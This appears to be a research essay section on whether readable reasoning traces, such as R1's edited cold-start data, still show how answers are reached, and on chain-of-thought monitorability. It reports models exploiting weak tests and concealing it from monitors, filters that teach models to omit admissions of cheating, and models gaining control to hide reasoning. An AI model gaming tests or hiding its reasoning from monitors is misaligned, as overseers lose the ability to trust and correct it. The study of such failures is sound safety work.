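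Restricting a model to Latin letters only loosely controls the language it reasons in. The model can still answer a French puzzle by reasoning in English, so the result for French does not show that reasoning in French preserves accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested language more directly by translating Swahili and Telugu traces into English and having models finish the problems from them. The models usually did better with the translations than with the originals, though both had the same content. Translation may have clarified a few steps, but the result agrees with that of Qi and colleagues, whose models lost accuracy after learning to reason in Japanese, Thai or Telugu.

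How much capability is lost by making reasoning readable depends heavily on who needs to read it. The loss should be small for an English speaker using a model trained mostly on English, but it can be large for a Telugu speaker. R1's developers avoided the largest losses by optimising it for English and Chinese, its strongest languages.

### The legibility tax

Researchers measured a trade-off between accuracy and legibility before R1 existed. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to train a model to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a smaller, weaker model could check. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier estimates the probability that it is correct. In some rounds the prover has to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, which trains the verifier not to accept a solution just because it is persuasive. The trained prover got about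 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, argue that the legibility tax came from training one model both to solve problems correctly and to make its solutions checkable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver only for correct answers, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer, and it earned more reward for making correct solutions more convincing and incorrect ones less convincing.

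| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so it can have lowered accuracy very little. The last row shows the researchers' own version of the 2024 method. Its deficit is much larger than the original 20 points, which suggests that their set-up put the method at an unusual disadvantage. Kim and Lee also suggest that the accuracy loss arose because the original prover could not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

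R1's cold start also separated solving from rewriting. R1-Zero solved the problems, and people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the solutions. But R1 then had to solve new problems in the rewritten style, which could affect its accuracy. Kim and Lee's method doesn't change how the solver works, but it needs a second model to translate every answer, and a reader who sees only the translation doesn't see the solver's own text.

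### Whether unreadable text helps

When Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell. This suggests that unreadable text is more useful than no text, but a developer wants to know how it compares with readable text. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it continues unreadably, 30% when it has to stop, and 65% when it continues readably. Cutting off the reasoning would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, even though teaching the model to write readably would raise it by 5.

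Jose's other test comes closer to the developer's question. It found almost no overall link between legibility and accuracy. Legibility correlated with higher or lower accuracy on many individual questions, but these correlations cancelled out. Some of them would arise by chance with samples of that size. If the rest are real, a readability filter would help on some questions and hurt on others while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

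In Jose's original run of R1, 42 of the 60 least readable traces ended in a wrong answer. Faulty hosting probably damaged both the text and the answers, so this is weak evidence about R1's training. But the better-hosted copy in the rerun was more accurate without the gibberish, so R1's accuracy evidently did not depend on it.

The association between unreadable text and failure does not prove that the text causes the failure. Wang and colleagues found that language mixing increases with difficulty, and Li and colleagues noticed that QwQ sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck, then often failed anyway. Hard questions could cause both the unreadable text and the wrong answers. Because hard problems tend to produce more unreadable text, a filter that removes it tends to discard those problems, even when the text itself has no value.

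Switching between two languages the model handles well sometimes improves accuracy, perhaps by a few points on competition mathematics, but nonsense has not outperformed readable reasoning. A filter that removes only nonsense should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, while a strict ban on foreign words is more likely to reduce it.

### Temporary losses and lasting expenses

Dev1's deficit on AIME was temporary, since later training more than made up for it. But if a model reasons better in another language, a language restriction hurts its performance for as long as the developer enforces it, and more reinforcement learning will not remove the loss. R1's remaining deficits on CNMO and GPQA Diamond could be either temporary or tied to the restriction. Extending R1's training to match R1-Zero's would help show which.

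The financial cost of R1's readable data was modest. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, 3.4% of the total for R1-Zero and R1. Those 5,000 hours don't include training the model that supplied the cold-start traces. A developer with no reasoning model to sample from would first have to train something like R1-Zero, which took 101,000 hours. *Reasoning Curriculum* avoided this step by using R1's answers.

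DeepSeek-AI does not report what it spent on annotators. If rewriting and checking a trace took 15 minutes, 1,000 traces would take 250 hours. At $40 an hour, that would cost $10,000, as much as the computing for the data. A developer pays this once, or again each time the style drifts and the data needs replacing.

Wordier reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. If a tenth of that were conversational phrasing, it would add about 880 tokens to each answer. Readable text doesn't have to be longer, though. Kim and Lee's translations became shorter and better structured during training.

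## Whether a readable trace still shows how the answer was reached

R1-Zero reached its answers by writing raw, sometimes messy text. For the cold start, DeepSeek-AI trained a new model on edited versions of that text, which are easier to read but did not produce the answers attached to them. This may not matter to a user who only wants a clear explanation, but someone checking the new model for mistakes or bad intentions needs to know whether it works through problems in the new style or has only learned to write that way.

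### What fine-tuning on edited traces teaches

The cold-start objective splits into two parts:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

The first part trains the model to write the edited trace z for question x, and the second trains it to give the answer y after that trace. Neither part requires the answer to depend on the trace. A model that can work out the answer from the question alone will do well on the second part whatever the trace contains.

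In the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5, the model that wrote the raw trace reached 46, noticed its mistake and subtracted 6 again, while the edited version subtracts 12 straight away. To write "12" there, the new model must already have worked out, without writing it down, that the six shared numbers count twice. A large model can easily do that. If an editor removes a harder step, the new model may learn to do that step internally, where a reader can't see it, or to write the next line confidently without having done the work.

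Some evidence suggests that a model can learn from traces that don't support their answers. Li, Cao and colleagues' model lost little accuracy when most of the digits in its training traces were random. But the model wrote new traces during the test, and the arithmetic in those may have been correct.

Rewriting traces for style can also affect what a model discloses. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on restyled mathematics traces revealed less in its reasoning on other tasks, even when nobody asked it to hide anything. The training data used many voices, each specified in the prompt, whereas R1's annotators used one. The effect may therefore come from practice at changing style on request, which R1's cold start did not provide.

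The objection is weaker for R1's second supervised stage. DeepSeek-AI apparently did not rewrite those 600,000 reasoning traces or remove steps from them, so the new model learned from the same text the checkpoint had used to reach its answers. The new model could still imitate that text without using it to reach its own answers.

### How reinforcement learning could reconnect them

The reinforcement learning that followed the cold start could make R1 depend on the new text to work out its answers, as R1-Zero did on its raw text. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, a trace that works through some of them makes a correct answer more likely, so training reinforces traces of that kind.

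Whether a readable trace shows how the answer was reached depends on whether the model needs the trace to reach it. Suppose half of a model's traces for a question contain real working and the other half contain only empty phrases. If the traces with working lead to a correct answer 70% of the time and the empty ones 30% of the time, GRPO gives them average advantages of +0.4 and −0.4. If both kinds succeed 90% of the time, their average advantages are equal, and training does not favor real working.

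The evidence mildly favours the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning again. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, fine-tuning on good traces increased the reasoning's influence on the answer, and that influence kept growing during reinforcement learning. The dependence on training data in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* is also consistent with this idea, since we would expect it if only some problems require written reasoning.

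The connection between a trace and how the answer was reached may weaken as models improve, because newer models may solve problems without the written reasoning that older models needed. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can do more after fine-tuning without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI reached the same conclusion in November 2026 and found that some changes to model architecture have a similar effect. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete without a trace has roughly doubled each year.

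### Tests that could settle the question

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a trace by changing the trace and letting the model continue. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four changes from earlier research: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. In the example above, a researcher could change "take 12 away" to "take 14 away". If the model then answers 38, it has used the number in the trace. If it still answers 40, it has either ignored the number or noticed the mistake, and any text it writes before the answer may show which.

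Paraphrasing a reasoning trace tests whether its words have private meanings for the model. If a faithful paraphrase makes the model much less accurate, the exact words probably mattered in a way that an ordinary reader would miss.

Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning restores the answer's dependence on the trace by giving one copy of a base model a cold start on raw traces and another a cold start on edited versions of the same traces. They would repeat these tests on both copies as reinforcement learning continued, separating problems the models could solve without a trace from those they could not. If it does restore that dependence, the copy trained on edited text should come to rely on its traces as much as the other copy does, at least on problems that require them. A lasting gap on those problems would support the objection. DeepSeek-AI's scores for R1's checkpoints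 can't be used to settle this because they measure ability, not whether the answers depend on the traces.

These tests don't measure an important part of faithfulness. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours answer B. The model could write a detailed argument for B and use every line of it, yet never mention that it argued for B because of the professor's opinion. The trace would still pass the test, because changing the argument would change the answer.

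### Selecting traces by how they look

A readability filter could make such omissions more common. As an earlier section showed, filtering acts as a reward, so discarding traces for how they read puts optimisation pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning, and expects that enough such pressure would make the traces less useful for monitoring.

However, rules about language and layout do not penalise a model for admitting anything. If a model writes in short English paragraphs that it will rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, the trace passes R1's filter. The rules could still remove admissions by accident, for example if models tended to discuss cheating in long paragraphs or alongside blocks of code.

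A model judge that grades overall quality is riskier, because it may mark a trace down for admitting an exploit. Suppose 1,000 coding solutions pass their tests, 100 of them by exploiting weak tests, and 80 of those 100 admit it in the trace. Suppose also that the rules pass 90% of every kind of trace, while the judge passes 10% of the traces that admit an exploit and 90% of the rest.

| Kind of trace | Before filtering | After language and layout rules | After the quality judge |
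|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Exploit, admitted | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Exploit, not mentioned | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of exploits admitted | 80% | 80% | 31% |

The judge reduces exploits from 10% of the traces to about 3%, but most of the traces that still contain exploits don't mention them. A model fine-tuned on this data would therefore learn to exploit tests less often, and to mention it less often when it does. Better tests would remove exploits whether or not the traces mention them.

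A developer who still wants a judge to catch fluent nonsense could instruct it to ignore admissions in a trace, then test the judge on pairs of traces that differ only in the admission.

Light pressure on traces may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. One round of filtering for language and layout should be safer still, because it doesn't grade what the trace reveals and gives the model no chance to adapt to the filter.

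### Training models to disclose influences

Fu and colleagues used a model judge for the opposite purpose, to select traces that clearly showed an influence on the answer. They built pairs of prompts in which the second added something to the first, such as a medical finding, a suggested answer, pressure to do badly on a test or an incentive to misstate a fact. They then trained models to describe in their traces how the addition affected the answer.

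They tried three methods, each starting from the original model. For supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model received private guidance to explain how it had used or rejected the addition. A language model screened the resulting traces for unclear explanations, contradictions between reasoning and answer, and leaks of the private guidance, making small repairs where it could. The student then learned to produce the remaining traces without the guidance. This resembles R1's filtering stage, but the screen checked what the traces disclosed rather than their language and layout.

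For reinforcement learning, a response earned 4 points if it gave the answer the addition was meant to produce and its trace credited the addition. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true and earned nothing if neither was. On a deception task, a model therefore earned more by deceiving and admitting it than by staying honest, so it would be strange for a developer to adopt this reward unchanged.

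For on-policy distillation, the teacher was the frozen copy with private guidance, and the student learned to match it on the trace but not on the final answer.

When scoring the results, Fu and colleagues had to account for answers that would have been the same without the addition. Suppose a model gives a suggested answer in 80 of 100 attempts with the suggestion and 20 of 100 without it. The suggestion must have caused at least 60 of the 80. Suppose also that a monitor reading the traces detects the suggestion's influence in 48 of the 80. If all 48 are among those 60, the monitor has detected 80% of the cases the suggestion caused. If the 48 include the 20 answers the model would have given anyway, it has detected only 28 of 60, or 47%. Fu and colleagues proved that the true detection rate lies between these bounds. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an earlier OpenAI paper, had used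 the upper bound as its measure of sensitivity.

Fu and colleagues multiplied each bound by how well the monitor avoided false alarms when the model did not give the suggested answer. They tested each model on 12 tasks with three monitors (Qwen3-32B, Llama3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B). The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged across monitors, with the upper-bound score first and the lower-bound score second.

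| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5 / 63.0 | 75.9 / 71.0 | 73.7 / 70.8 | 75.0 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.5 / 62.6 | 70.3 / 67.4 | 70.2 / 64.9 | 69.6 / 65.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 45.7 / 37.5 | 59.3 / 45.9 | 65.8 / 53.1 | 53.0 / 41.9 |

Every method raised these averages, but the gains varied with the monitor. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral's upper-bound score from 45.8 to 76.3 with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, but only from 48.1 to 57.3 with Llama. The table doesn't establish which method is best, because supervised fine-tuning got more tuning and ran for four epochs, while the others ran for one.

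A readable trace can mislead, as one of the tasks shows. The model has to market a VPN app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data, and it is warned that downloads may suffer if it doesn't promote privacy. In its original trace, Qwen3.5-9B refuses to put downloads ahead of honesty, then recommends promoting privacy anyway. After each kind of training, the model gives the pressure for downloads as its reason in the trace, and all three monitors detect this every time.

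The trained traces match their answers better, but their explanations may still be wrong. The original model also promoted privacy while saying it had rejected the pressure, so the pressure may not have caused the choice. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores do not establish that the traces are more faithful. They also did not test whether models could still hide an influence when told to.

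### Restoring what compression removes

Traces can also become less informative when developers train models to reason more briefly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty and rated its traces for coverage and legibility on Emmons and colleagues' scales. They combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, so a trace needed high ratings on both to score well. The combined score fell on all three of their tests.

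They then trained the compressed model to make its traces more informative about its outputs. For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for one trace and its output is

log(probability of the output after its own trace / average probability of the output after all the traces)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the logarithm is about 1.07. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because the choice of trace makes no difference.

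If all four traces work through a hard problem correctly and reach the same answer, the reward could be close to zero even though the model would have failed without a trace. The reward therefore measures whether different traces lead to different outputs, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the answer depends on written reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues limited the reward for traces that were already informative, so that training focused on the least informative ones. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs it produces after a given trace, which discourages it from giving familiar words new, private meanings.

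| Test | Score before compression | After compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the further training recovered about 0.18 of the roughly 0.31 points the model had lost on a four-point scale, while keeping most of the token savings. Recovery was much weaker on AIME, perhaps because the extra training used science questions from the larger GPQA set. The score measures whether a trace is complete and clear, so a trace invented after the model had reached its answer could still score well.

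Anwar and colleagues also tested a more serious failure, using a small coding model that had learned to exploit tests and hide this from a monitor. After their training, the share of solutions that exploited the tests fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining exploits, up from 1.4% before the training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Training undamaged models with the same method also gave their reasoning more influence on the final answer.

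### Control over the trace

Fine-tuning on another model's traces might also teach a model to control what its own traces contain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their traces, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. No leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI considered this reassuring, because a model that cannot follow such instructions may also struggle to hide its reasoning from a monitor. Compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

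In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase controllability. The reinforcement learning finding need not conflict with the March result, which came from one small model trained on mathematics with no reward for following instructions about its trace. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, the November study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Larger models were somewhat more controllable in the March tests, and training on a wider range of tasks may reward a general ability to follow instructions. Trace length could also explain part of the OLMo result, since models complied less when they reasoned for longer and reinforcement learning often makes traces longer.

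The low scores from March are out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports later figures from OpenAI for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

The finding about model-generated data applies more directly to cold starts, since another model usually writes most of the examples. If that model shapes its reasoning to suit instructions, a student model might learn to do the same by imitating its traces. Data from R1-Zero would be less risky in this way than data from a recent general-purpose model, because R1-Zero wasn't trained to follow instructions. But DeepSeek-V3, which was trained to follow instructions, rewrote much of R1-Zero's text in a set style.

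Giving a model more control over its trace does not necessarily make the trace less informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls the relationship between controllability and monitorability an open question, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Yong and colleagues found that controllability and monitorability changed together in the models they trained, but the restyled traces could have caused each change separately.
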